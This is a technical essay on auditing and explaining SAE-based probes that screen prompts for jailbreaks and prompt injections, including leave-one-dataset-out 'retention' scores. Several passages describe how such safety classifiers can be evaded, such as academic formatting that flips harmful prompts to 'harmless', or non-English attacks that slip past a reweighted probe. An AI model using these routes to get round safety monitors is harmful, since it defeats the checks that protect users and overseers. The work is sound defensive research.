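In a parallel experiment on photographs of birds, SHAP, the best of five methods, placed 69 per cent of its attribution on the altered region when that region covered 40 per cent of the picture, although nearly all of the attribution should have fallen there. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This matters for prompts that a classifier blocks partly because they lack features of ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers try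 their explanation method on a classifier guaranteed to use a known cue before applying it to the real one.

### Artefacts that nobody suspects

In these tests the researchers knew which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not know the cue. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and compared them with classifiers that ignored all three.

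On hand X-rays that carried the tag, four attribution methods produced maps that resembled the correct one, with similarity scores between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the methods also tended to highlight the tag when the classifier ignored it, and those maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same target. A developer could therefore see the tag highlighted in the explanation of a sound classifier. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no sharp outline for a reader to notice.

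The researchers then showed explanations of a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. Those who had not been warned about artefacts gave the faulty classifier a median of 3 when they saw attributions and 4 when they saw only its predictions. The attributions made them more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. A warning did not lower the median among people who saw attributions. The median was 2 only among people who were warned and saw a different kind of explanation, TCAV, which tests whether a classifier depends on a concept the user names.

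*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to compare explanation methods on this task and concluded, more hopefully, that some may reveal artefacts the user doesn't know about. Neither result transfers directly to safety classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, and the false alarm they found cannot arise from the arithmetic of a linear probe, because a feature with a weight of zero always gets a share of zero.

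More recent work looks for artefacts that were not planted. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose superficial patterns in training texts, each written as a small program that checks a text for the pattern. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate samples. Then they had a language model edit texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

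The last step matters because a classifier may not learn to use a correlation in its training data. In one dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86). Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on that dataset. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested. RoBERTa relied on six, and was unaffected by the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. An explanation that attributed a prediction to "never" would therefore have been right for BERT but wrong for RoBERTa. The edits used to test the patterns often removed several at once, so part of the effect credited to one pattern may come from another. The study did not test attributions, but its method could provide the independent evidence needed to test them on naturally occurring artefacts.

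### How an SAE can lose the cue

Attributions for a linear probe on SAE features will include any cue the probe uses that has its own feature, but the SAE may have no feature for that cue. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a test called spurious correlation removal, which comes close to a planted-artefact test for SAEs. Researchers train a classifier to recognise people's professions from biased data, in which an irrelevant signal correlates with profession. They train a second probe to detect that signal, find the SAE features that contribute most to this probe, and set them to zero. If a classifier retrained without those features does better on balanced data, the SAE had isolated the signal. However, researchers must already know the signal to train the second probe, and the test does not show whether a person reading the biased classifier's own attributions would have noticed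 it.

SAEs can also mix a cue with other features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The SAE mixed part of one feature's direction into the directions it learned for others when those features tended to occur together, but not when they were uncorrelated. The paper links such errors to allowing the wrong number of features to be active at once.

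An invented example shows how this can disguise an artefact. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for dangerous chemicals and the second for role-play, and the main probe has weights of 0 and 4, so it ignores chemicals. The two often occurred together in the text used to train the SAE, so the SAE has one feature for both, with direction (0.8, 0.6). The feature's most striking examples concern chemicals, so its label is "dangerous chemicals". A prompt with activation (0.8, 0.6) activates the feature at a strength of 1. The feature's share of the logit is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the SAE error is zero. The explanation therefore has one line, "dangerous chemicals", although all of the 2.4 comes from role-play.

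Suppose a plain question about chemicals has activation (1, 0). If the feature is active at 0.8, it contributes 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 to the probe's score. The error is (0.36, −0.48), which contributes −1.92 and cancels it. The question therefore adds nothing to the probe's score, but a list without the error term would show chemicals as a reason to block it.

A cue may also be spread over many features. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* gives this as one of two possible reasons why an SAE trained on general text could not represent the refusal direction with only a few features; the other is that the SAE lacked the relevant concepts. A planted cue spread out this way could have the largest total effect on the score without any of its features appearing near the top of the list.

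### The academic-formatting case

The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's preliminary note on classifiers for prompts about biological weapons. Bricken and colleagues found an artefact that they had not planted and had no reason to suspect. They trained a probe on SAE features using synthetic prompts, then looked at the examples that activated the features with the most influential weights. One feature with a large negative weight, which counted towards "harmless", was active on text that asked for the formatting of an academic publication. Essay length and heading style have no obvious bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

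A negative weight alone did not prove that the classifier was relying on an artefact, since classifiers also use features to correct errors in other features. The researchers therefore counted how often the feature was active. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10 to 15 per cent of the prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data, but the pattern was useless for recognising dangerous requests elsewhere.

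They then set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on all but two of the synthetic datasets and stayed about the same on a dataset called "human". This is consistent with several of the synthetic datasets sharing an artefact. A developer who looked only at the synthetic results would have put the feature back.

In the final check, the researchers added such formatting to harmful prompts. This switched most verdicts to "harmless" for both the feature-based probe and the probe on raw activations, whereas phrases chosen by inspecting raw activations switched few. The feature therefore revealed a weakness in the raw-activation probe, which does not use SAE features. This is better evidence than agreement between two sets of scores, because the researchers used one probe to predict how the other would respond to a change in the text.

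The researchers found the artefact partly because they inspected the classifier's weights as a whole and read training examples instead of relying on a short label. The artefact was also peculiar enough to stand out. By contrast, a role-play feature in a jailbreak detector would look reasonable to most readers, even if the classifier reacted to harmless role-play, such as a school play.

A list produced only for blocked prompts would probably have missed the formatting feature too. The feature lowers the score, so it never appears among the reasons for a block, and the harmful prompts it lets through get no explanation. To find artefacts that make a classifier too lenient, a developer has to examine negative contributions and prompts that passed.

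### How a label can hide an artefact

An analyst usually sees a feature's label rather than the texts behind it. The label summarises the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and someone may shorten it to fit a table. If those passages share both a subject and a source, nobody can tell from them which of the two activates the feature. The same ambiguity lets the classifier learn artefacts.

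Feature 31897, for example, has the largest weight (17.55) of the ten features listed in Fomin's explanation of a flagged role-play prompt. Its activation is 0.77, and its contribution of 13.44 is the second largest. The SAE probe's probability of 0.896 corresponds to a logit of about 2.15, so the prompt would have passed easily without this feature. Its label in the list is "Harmful AI responses". According to the Zenity Labs post, the same feature detects conversations "from LMSYS chat data" in which an assistant gives incorrect, inconsistent or potentially harmful answers. LMSYS is a research group that released a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

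The short label leaves out the dataset's name and the incorrect, inconsistent answers. An analyst who reads it sees a good reason to block the prompt. The longer description suggests that the feature may respond to a certain kind of chat transcript, whether or not the content is harmful.

That possibility is unproven. None of Fomin's 18 datasets is an LMSYS collection, so the feature does not simply identify one of the probe's training sources. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of language models, reports that the harmful features in its SAEs for Llama reflect parts of the LMSYS data on which it trained them. If this SAE learned about harmful conversations from similar data, the dataset's name would only indicate where the examples came from. The description may well be machine-written, because Neuronpedia credits the label of another feature from the same SAE to Google's Gemini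 2.0 Flash.

A developer could settle the question by measuring the feature on harmful and harmless text from both LMSYS and other sources. If it is active on harmless LMSYS conversations but not on harmful text from other sources, it detects the source. If the pattern is reversed, the short label is fair. Fomin also reads the activations at the end of the user's message, before the assistant has responded, so the feature might represent the kind of answer likely to follow, a possibility neither label mentions.

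Other lines in the same list fit the prompt even less well. The prompt is in plain English and asks a fictional AI about chemistry, but three of the ten features are labelled "Non-English/encoding", "Garbled characters" and "Multilingual". Together they add 15.3 to the logit. A fourth, which adds 2.29, has a label about inappropriate content involving minors. Fomin discusses five features that match the prompt but not these four. The contributions may all be correct, but an analyst who cannot see the prompt could suspect the user of something that isn't in it.

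One likely cause is that a label describes the passages that activate a feature most, while a prompt may activate it only slightly. The feature with the label about minors had an activation of 0.38. If its top passages have much higher activations, they may be a poor guide to what it responds to at 0.38. The teacher's classroom exercise could be mislabelled in the same way. If the strongest examples for a role-play feature are all abusive, the feature may be labelled "toxic role-play", and the exercise would appear under that name. The artefact, a reaction to role-play in general, would then look like a legitimate reaction to toxicity.

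Few studies have measured how accurate such labels are, and those have been small. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studied 75 features of an SAE for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, chosen because their average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the labels. Two researchers rated the quality of a sample of 25, with a mean score of 0.76 out of 1. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.648, where 1 is perfect. A mean of 0.76 is consistent with every label being roughly right, but also with a quarter being worthless, which would be much worse for an analyst.

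Even a careful label can mislead when a feature has two meanings. Habibi and colleagues used their 75 features in a linear model that predicts how inclined Llama is to refuse a prompt. One feature was active on harmful prompts asking for conspiracy theories, such as a fake moon landing, and on harmless prompts asking to extract subject lines from company emails. The linear model gives both uses the same weight, and the emails made that weight negative, so the feature predicts that Llama will comply. Someone who knew only about the conspiracy theories would conclude that asking for one makes Llama more willing to answer. Showing examples from both groups of prompts next to the label would have revealed the emails.

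## Finding artefact features by leaving datasets out

When labels don't reliably reveal artefacts, a developer can check how the probe's weights depend on its training data. If the probe learned to use a feature because of a quirk in one dataset, that feature should lose most of its weight when the developer retrains the probe without that dataset. Fomin measures this loss with a score called retention.

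### How to calculate retention

Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ(−i) its weight in a probe trained without dataset i. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ(−i) / wⱼ.

A retention of 0.9 means that the feature keeps at least 90 per cent of its weight whichever dataset the developer leaves out. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a probe on the SAE features of prompts from all the datasets, and record each feature's weight.
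2. Leave out one dataset, train again with the same settings, and record the new weights. Repeat this for every dataset. Fomin needs 18 refits, because here he counts the small Gandalf dataset separately from Mosscap.
3. Divide each new weight by the original one, skipping features whose original weight is practically zero.
4. Keep the smallest ratio for each feature. Raise negative values to 0 and lower values above 2 to 2.
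5. Take the 50 features with the largest original weights, positive or negative, and flag those with a retention of 0.5 or less.

Fomin calls the flagged features dataset shortcuts. He considers features with a retention near 1 likely to capture genuine attack patterns.

To see how the score works, suppose a developer trains a probe on three datasets. In the email dataset, every attack arrives in an email and every harmless prompt is a plain question. The tools dataset contains outputs from software tools, some with hidden commands and some without. The chat dataset contains jailbreaks and ordinary questions. Attackers in all three sometimes tell the assistant to adopt a persona.

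| Feature | Weight, all datasets | Without emails | Without tools | Without chat | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Email header | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.10 |
| Tool injection | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.08 |

The email-header feature is an artefact, since most emails are harmless, and its retention of 0.10 correctly identifies it as one. The tool-injection feature is a real sign of an attack, since it is active only on outputs that contain a hidden command. But it gets the worst score of the three because only one dataset contains attacks of that kind.

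Taking the minimum means that only losses of weight count. HiddenLayer's review suggested that Jayavibhav may label some plain requests for dangerous things as benign. If so, leaving that dataset out should raise the weight of a feature that responds to such requests. This increase would be useful evidence that datasets conflict, but a ratio above 1 never lowers a feature's retention.

Setting negative values to 0 also discards information. If a developer leaves out LLMail's malicious emails, the benign Enron emails remain, and the weight of an email feature could turn negative. This change of sign would mean that the remaining data contradict the original weight, whereas a fall to zero may only mean that they contain no examples of the feature, yet both get a retention of 0. Among the 200 features with the largest weights, 21 changed sign in at least one of Fomin's refits, so a developer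 would do well to keep the original ratios.

### The flagged features on Llama and Gemma

Fomin flagged 14 of the 50 features (28 per cent) on Llama-3.1-8B and 44 per cent on Gemma-3-27B. Most of the flagged Llama features depended on datasets that contain only attacks: six on Mosscap, three on LLMail and two on Yanismiraoui, a set of about 1,000 multilingual jailbreaks. Fewer depended on mixed datasets such as Jayavibhav and SafeGuard.

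He then grouped the features by firing ratio, the share of malicious prompts that activate a feature divided by the share of benign prompts that do.

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio of 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 ("pure") | 6 ("context-dependent") |
| Not flagged | 13 | 23 |

A pure artefact is a feature that identifies a dataset, such as one for the layout of the Enron emails. A context-dependent artefact is active in several datasets, and whether it predicts malice depends on which ones the developer includes. A feature for passwords, for example, might be active both on Mosscap's attacks and on ordinary requests for technical help. Most prompts about passwords are malicious when the training data includes Mosscap and harmless when it doesn't. One feature with a high firing ratio in Fomin's study kept only 3 per cent of its weight when he left out Jayavibhav. A developer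 who checked only how often each feature was active on attacks and on harmless prompts would not have flagged it.

However, the firing ratio does not quite measure this distinction. A feature active on every Mosscap prompt and nowhere else would identify its dataset perfectly. But because all the Mosscap prompts are attacks, its firing ratio would be infinite and it would count as context-dependent. The division also depends heavily on the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 1.5 to 1.0 makes 11 of the 14 flagged features context-dependent, while raising it to 2.0 leaves only one.

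The number of flagged features also depends on the retention threshold. A threshold of 0.3 flags 14 per cent of the top 50 features on Llama, and a threshold of 0.7 flags 56 per cent. Seven features have a retention of up to 0.3, another seven fall between 0.3 and 0.5, and 14 more fall between 0.5 and 0.7. The scores have no gap that would separate artefacts from real cues. The flagged share also grows with the number of features examined, from 25 per cent of the top 20 to 43 per cent of the top 200.

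Random variation may explain part of the increase at 0.7. Across the refits, a weight varied on average by 0.16 of its size. If a feature's 18 ratios were drawn at random from a normal distribution around 1 with that spread, the smallest would typically be about 0.71. A threshold of 0.7 would then flag about 43 per cent of such features, and a threshold of 0.5 about 2 per cent, even though none of them depended on any particular dataset. This estimate is rough because the refits share most of their data, but it supports Fomin's choice of 0.5 over 0.7.

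Fomin chooses the 50 features by weight alone, so his count may miss features that often appear in explanations because their activations are high.

### Comparison with four other measures

To check that retention identifies informative features, Fomin compared the two groups on four other measures. Consistency is how evenly a feature is active on attacks across datasets. Information gain is how much knowing whether the feature is active reduces uncertainty about the label. Cohen's d is the difference between the feature's average activation on malicious and on benign prompts, divided by the spread of its activations. The SHAP difference compares the feature's average contribution to the logit on malicious and on benign prompts.

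| Measure | Mean, not flagged | Mean, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across datasets | 0.454 | 0.146 |
| Information gain | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| Cohen's d | 0.476 | 0.307 |
| SHAP difference | 1.079 | 0.320 |

The flagged features did worse on all four measures, with p-values between 0.002 and 0.026. The weakest result, for Cohen's d, would not be significant after correcting for four tests, but the overall pattern is clear.

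These results show that the flagged features are less informative across the benchmark as a whole, but not that they are artefacts, because a reliable sign of a rare attack would also score poorly. For example, a feature with an activation of 1 on all 1,054 InjecAgent attacks and 0 on everything else would never give a false positive. But InjecAgent makes up only 1 per cent of the benchmark, so the feature's information gain would be about 0.011 and its Cohen's d about 0.21, both below the averages for the flagged features. Its consistency would be below zero, and its SHAP difference would match the flagged average only if its weight were about 15.

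The four measures all depend on how common a feature is in the same collection of prompts, although Fomin describes them as independent. They could identify a feature whose low retention was due to chance, but they could not rule out that the tool-injection feature is a dataset artefact.

### What low retention can mean

Comparing datasets to find artefacts predates retention. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) looked for words that were important to a model's predictions on one dataset but not on another. "Spielberg" may help to predict whether a film review is favourable but not whether a restaurant review is, so the method marks it as a likely artefact. The same reasoning would count against "undercooked", which is useless for film reviews but a good reason to classify a restaurant review as unfavourable.

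In Fomin's benchmark, leaving out a dataset often can't distinguish these two cases. Refitting without Mosscap removes both the LIGHTHOUSE system prompt, which is an artefact, and attempts to extract the password, which are real attacks, so a feature that loses its weight may have responded to either. Yanismiraoui poses the same problem because it is the only dataset described as consisting of multilingual jailbreaks.

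The firing ratios provide some evidence against the innocent explanation. A specialised attack detector should be active far more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, but 13 of the 14 flagged features have a firing ratio below 2. If a feature is active on every Mosscap prompt, and is equally common among harmless prompts and other attacks, its ratio can be below 2 only if it is also active on more than about 17 per cent of the other prompts, which is too many for a specialised detector. The argument is weaker for small datasets, because a feature that is active on every Yanismiraoui prompt could have a ratio below 2 while being active on only about 2 per cent of other prompts. The ratio also ignores how strongly a feature is active, so it misses features that are weakly active on harmless prompts and strongly active on attacks.

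If the flagged features were mostly misleading, removing them should also help the probe with unfamiliar data. When Fomin ablated all of them on Llama, the mean AUC on the mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. He suggests that other features compensated, and he does not claim that the flagged features cause the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

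When Fomin read the activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that open the assistant's turn, the share of flagged features rose from 30 to 46 per cent, but the mean AUC on the mixed datasets also rose, from 0.867 to 0.904. These appear to be scores on datasets left out of training, in which case the version with more flagged features did better on new data. A developer should not use the number of flagged features to predict how well a probe will generalise.

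Near-duplicate features can also cause low retention. For example, the role-play and dialogue features could have weights of 3 and 1 in one probe and 1 and 3 in another without changing any decisions. If leaving out a dataset changes the weights from the first pair to the second, the role-play feature has a retention of 0.33 and is flagged. The dialogue feature has a retention of 1.0 if its weight never falls in the other refits. Fomin scores each feature separately, but a developer can detect this problem by adding up the weights of features that are usually active together and calculating one retention score for the total.

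### What high retention can mean

High retention shows only that the probe's weight on a feature does not depend on any single dataset. The feature may still be an artefact that several datasets share, rather than a real sign of malice.

The drama teacher's prompt could be an example. Suppose several of the datasets contain role-play jailbreaks and none contains much harmless role-play. Whichever dataset the developer leaves out, role-play still predicts malice in the others, so the feature keeps its weight. Its retention could be 0.90, like that of the persona feature in the example above. The probe would still block a harmless classroom exercise, and the high retention would seem to justify the block.

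Leaving out one dataset can fail to expose an artefact if another dataset shares it. When Fomin leaves out Mosscap, Gandalf's 114 prompts remain in training. They have the same system prompt and are also all attacks, so a feature for that system prompt may keep some of its weight. Merging the two datasets, as he does for his accuracy tests, would make this test stricter. The exact duplicates he found across the benign datasets may have a similar effect, because they include email headers and common instructional phrases. A feature that treats such phrases as a sign of harmlessness can keep its weight if copies of them remain in training.

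The score therefore depends on what the developer counts as one dataset. Splitting a large dataset in two would raise the retention of every artefact in it, even though the prompts stayed the same.

### Checks that could separate the explanations

A developer could group the datasets by type of attack and leave out one group at a time. This would reveal an artefact shared by all the jailbreak datasets, because no other jailbreaks would remain to support its weight. But it would also flag every real cue that is specific to jailbreaks, because those cues would lose their weight too. Fomin left out whole categories to measure accuracy but reports retention only for single datasets.

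The groups are more useful for deciding which scores to trust. If a feature for hidden commands loses its weight when InjecAgent is left out, even though BIPIA and LLMail remain, the developer has some reason to suspect that the weight came from InjecAgent's format. If the feature depends on Mosscap, the benchmark cannot test it, because the only comparable dataset is Gandalf, which has the same flaw.

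Fomin also mentions permutation importance but reports no results for it. A developer would train the probe without one dataset, shuffle a feature's activations among the prompts in that dataset, and measure the change in accuracy. A fall would show that the feature helps the probe on data it has never seen, while a rise would show that the feature makes the probe less accurate on that data, which is more direct evidence of an artefact than a lost weight.

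This check can also misjudge features. The tool-injection feature has a weight of only 0.2 in the probe trained without the tools dataset, so shuffling it would change almost nothing and it would look useless again. Shuffling within a dataset has no effect on a feature that has the same activation on every prompt in that dataset, such as one for a shared system prompt. To test such a feature, the developer would have to replace its activations with values from other datasets.

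Developers can also use information from outside the benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) notes that earlier methods for separating genuine cue words from spurious ones needed either human annotations or several datasets for the same task. It tries to avoid both by using the language model from before it was trained on the task. For the tool-injection feature, the developer can run a simpler test on tool outputs from a new source, checking whether the feature is active on the hidden commands and inactive on the rest. This requires no retraining, and a few dozen examples might be enough to show whether its low score was justified.

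### Older methods with stronger guarantees

Retention resembles three established statistical methods. Each comes with a mathematical guarantee that retention lacks, and the conditions for those guarantees show why.

The jackknife estimates the uncertainty of a result by recalculating it with one observation left out at a time. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) credits Tukey with suggesting in 1958 that it could supply standard errors, and describes a version that leaves out a whole group, or cluster, at a time. With G clusters, the squared standard error of a weight is

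((G − 1)/G) × the sum over i of (wⱼ(−i) − wⱼ)².

In the invented example, this gives weights of 2.0 for the persona feature (standard error 0.2), 3.0 for the email-header feature (standard error 2.2) and 2.5 for the tool-injection feature (standard error 1.9). The calculation uses the same refits as retention but leads to a more cautious conclusion. The three datasets establish the persona weight fairly well but provide little information about the other two, and the calculation gives no evidence that the email-header or tool-injection feature is an artefact.

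In economics, *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) recommends checking how each coefficient changes when one cluster, such as a school or state, is left out. A large change is a reason to investigate, since the model may not suit that cluster or its data may have been recorded wrongly. The paper also discusses variables that, like the tool-injection feature, are nonzero in only one cluster. Without that cluster, the data contain no information about the variable's coefficient, so the paper's software enters a zero and issues a warning. In Fomin's probes, the penalty on large weights also pulls the weight towards zero in this case, but there is no warning, so the feature looks extremely unstable.

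The jackknife's standard errors are reliable only when the clusters are independent, reasonably similar and numerous, and prompt datasets rarely meet these conditions. MacKinnon and colleagues warn about data in which a few clusters are much larger than the rest or a variable of interest occurs in only a few clusters. Fomin's 18 datasets range from 114 to 15,000 prompts, some share their method of construction, and many features probably depend on one or two of them. *Estimation and exclusion restrictions in clustered linear models* (2025) summarises Efron and Stein's result that, for independent observations from a single distribution, the jackknife tends to overstate uncertainty, which is the safer error. No such result covers a collection of datasets chosen because they were publicly available.

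Stability selection is designed to separate real predictors from noise when there are far more variables than observations. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, repeatedly draw a random half of the data, run a method that selects variables, and count how often it selects each one. They keep the variables selected in a large share of the halves. If π is the share required, q the average number of variables selected from a half and p the total number, then the expected number of noise variables kept is at most

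q² / ((2π − 1)p).

For example, a method that selects an average of 50 of 131,072 SAE features, with a required share of 0.9, would keep at most about 0.02 noise features. A developer can therefore choose the threshold to get a known error rate. Fomin's threshold of 0.5 is not tied to an error rate.

The bound assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that the noise variables are exchangeable, which in practice means that every noise variable must have the same chance of selection (*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, 2014). SAE features are unlikely to satisfy this, because some are active on most prompts and others on almost none. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduced a version that uses pairs of non-overlapping halves of the data, and its bounds require neither assumption, according to *Loss-guided Stability Selection*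 (2022). *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes a version for correlated variables, which is relevant to near-duplicate features.

However, none of these versions would find the artefacts in Fomin's benchmark. A random half of the benchmark contains about half of Mosscap, so a feature for the LIGHTHOUSE system prompt would predict malice in every half, and the method would select it every time. Stability selection protects against patterns that arise by chance, but dataset artefacts are real patterns in the data. Retention can find them because it removes whole datasets. But this means the refits no longer use random samples, which the proof of the error bound requires.

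### Invariant causal prediction

The method most similar to retention is invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* for data collected under several conditions, or environments. It relies on the fact that the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when other things change. The method tests whether each possible set of variables predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment. One version of the test, a form of LODO, fits a model without one environment and checks whether its errors on that environment are larger than chance would allow. The method then reports only the variables that belong to every set that passed.

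If the test wrongly rejects the true set of direct causes at most 5 per cent of the time, the method has at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting any variable that is not a direct cause. This holds even if the environments are too similar to identify all the causes, in which case the method reports fewer variables or none.

Invariant causal prediction differs from retention when datasets share an artefact. Suppose that role-play and dangerous content predict the label equally well, and in the same way, in every dataset. Both features would probably have high retention. In invariant causal prediction, the set containing only role-play passes the test, and so does the set containing only dangerous content. No feature belongs to both sets, so the method reports neither feature. It yields no conclusion about the drama teacher's role-play because the data cannot support one.

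The guarantee requires that the environments do not act directly on the outcome. They may change how common the causes are, but not how the causes determine the label. Fomin's benchmark violates this condition because 11 of its 17 datasets contain a single class, so choosing one of them fixes the label whatever the features are. Peters and colleagues describe an extension for cases in which a few environments affect the outcome directly, but here most of them do. On such data the test might reject every set of features, and the method would then report none.

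A method that searches for direct causes of the label can also miss features that are useful for detection. In many attack datasets, someone first decided to write a malicious prompt and then chose the words, so the features are consequences of the label rather than causes of it.

The search would be impractical for an SAE, because fifty features already form about 10¹⁵ possible sets and a full SAE has 131,072 features. A developer would first have to choose a short list of candidates.

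A different kind of benchmark could meet most of the conditions. The developer could collect ordinary traffic from several services, then have the same annotators label all of it under one definition of malice. The service would affect which prompts were collected but not how they were labelled. The teacher's exercise and a role-play jailbreak could appear in the same dataset, so a feature that responded to both could no longer predict malice merely from the prompts' source.

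## Whether filtering artefacts makes an explanation more faithful

Fomin also uses retention to change the explanations. He multiplies each feature's share of the logit by its retention, which gives the LODO-weighted attribution

zⱼwⱼrⱼ.

Multiplying a feature's share by its retention leaves the share unchanged when retention is 1 and removes the feature from the list when retention is 0. Retention exceeds 1 only when a feature's weight rises in every refit, so the multiplication nearly always shrinks the share. Fomin presents the method as a filter that removes dataset artefacts and makes each prompt's explanation more reliable.

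Filtering out artefacts can make an explanation less faithful, because the classifier may have relied on them. The argument for filtering assumes that features with low retention are artefacts and that artefacts are not good reasons for calling a prompt malicious, so a list without them should be more reliable. The first assumption is doubtful, because a real sign of a rare attack can also have low retention. Even if retention identified artefacts perfectly, the argument would confuse justification with explanation. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) distinguishes a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. An email's layout is a bad reason to block it, but if the classifier blocked the email because of its layout, a faithful explanation has to include the layout.

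### What the reported evidence measures

Fomin compared the weighted and unweighted lists on 1,000 prompts. Weighting changed the top 20 features for 98.1 per cent of the prompts. The features that moved down had a mean retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that moved up. He takes this as confirmation that the method systematically filters out features that depend on particular datasets.

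The direction of that difference follows from the formula, which multiplies each feature's share by its retention. If feature A has a larger share than feature B before weighting and a smaller one afterwards, B must have the higher retention. Every feature that drops out of the top 20 therefore has a lower retention than every feature that replaces it. This would be true even if the retention scores were random numbers. The result confirms that the multiplication worked as intended, but it is no evidence that the new list is better.

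The 98.1 per cent is also unsurprising. An average of 47 features are active at a token, so about 27 rank just outside the top 20. If the features in 20th and 21st place have shares of 0.50 and 0.49, and retentions of 0.95 and 0.98, their weighted shares are 0.475 and 0.480, and they swap places. The prompt then counts towards the 98.1 per cent, even though both features are stable and the explanation has hardly changed.

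Explanations changed the most for prompts from LLMail and Mosscap, which Fomin connects with the known artefacts in those datasets. However, nine of the 14 features he flagged on Llama had lost their weight when he left out one of these two datasets. Prompts from the two datasets presumably activate more of the features that the formula shrinks, whether those features are artefacts or real signs of attacks that appear in no other dataset.

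The promoted features' mean retention of 0.990 is harder to explain. Retention is the smallest of 18 ratios, and even the unflagged features among the 50 with the largest weights averaged only 0.730. The promoted features must be unusually stable, and a developer should find out what they respond to before presenting them as better reasons.

Fomin leaves human evaluation of the weighted lists to future work and reports no deletion test. For a linear probe, the result of such a test is known in advance, because the list with the largest total share always does best. If both lists contain only features that raise the score, the weighted list can at best tie with the unweighted one on comprehensiveness, and it does worse whenever it replaces a feature with one that has a smaller share.

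A human evaluation might well favour the weighted list even if it were no more faithful, because people would probably find "imperative verb" a more convincing reason to block an email than "email header", whichever the classifier had used. Freiesleben and König warn against fitting explanations to human intuition in this way.

### An email flagged because of its header

An invented example shows how the filter can change an explanation. A supplier emails a company asking it to confirm a delivery date, and the classifier that screens the company's automated assistant flags the message. Two features are active, one for email headers and one for imperative verbs.

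| | Share of the logit | Retention | Weighted share | Logit without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email header | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Imperative verb | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Bias | −1.0 | | −1.0 | |
| Total | 2.5 | | −0.25 | |

Weighting replaces the header with the verb at the top of the list. Deleting the verb leaves a logit of 2.0, or a probability of 0.88, so the classifier would still flag the email, whereas deleting the header leaves a logit of −0.5, and the email would pass. The filter has therefore moved the header, which caused the block, below a feature that made no difference to the outcome.

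The weighted shares and the bias add up to −0.25, which is below the threshold. The weighted list therefore explains why the email should have passed, although the classifier flagged it.

This misleads everyone who reads the list. The supplier rewrites "confirm the date" as a question, and the classifier blocks the email again. The analyst sees an imperative verb, which is typical of prompt injections, and takes a false alarm more seriously. The developer, who could fix the fault by collecting harmless emails, doesn't learn that the classifier reacts to headers.

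The filter doesn't help the drama teacher either, because a role-play artefact with a retention of 0.90 keeps nine tenths of its share. The filter would also cut the tool-injection feature's share from 2.5 to 0.2, because that feature's retention is 0.08. The feature is a real sign of an attack, so the analyst could overlook the best evidence that the alert was real.

### The classifier that the weighted list describes

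The weighted list is an exact explanation, but of a different classifier. If a developer multiplied every weight in the SAE probe by the feature's retention, the new probe would compute

s′ = w₁r₁z₁ + w₂r₂z₂ + … + b.

Each LODO-weighted attribution is exactly the feature's contribution to s′, relative to a baseline of zero. Nobody has deployed the probe that produces s′, and Fomin reports no accuracy for it. It would have classified the supplier's email the opposite way.

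*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) quotes Cynthia Rudin, a critic of explanations added to opaque models after the fact, who argues that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. LODO weighting raises the practical question of whether the original probe is needed. If the developer believes that the weighted probe relies on better reasons, she could use it to make the decisions, and its attributions would then be faithful to the deployed system. If she doesn't trust it to make decisions, it is unclear why its reasons should be shown as the explanation for another probe's decision.

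The weighted classifier may be inaccurate. The bias was fitted together with the original weights, so shrinking the weights alone shifts every score. Features also correct one another's errors. In the earlier example with the logit 4A + 4B − 6, feature B, which responds to languages other than English, makes up for feature A's weaker response to harmful requests in those languages. Suppose only one dataset contains much text in other languages, so B has a retention of 0.1 while A has 1. The weighted classifier computes 4A + 0.4B − 6. A malicious prompt in another language, with A = B = 1, now gets a logit of −1.6 instead of 2 and passes. The filter would treat B as an artefact, even though the classifier can't catch this attack without it.

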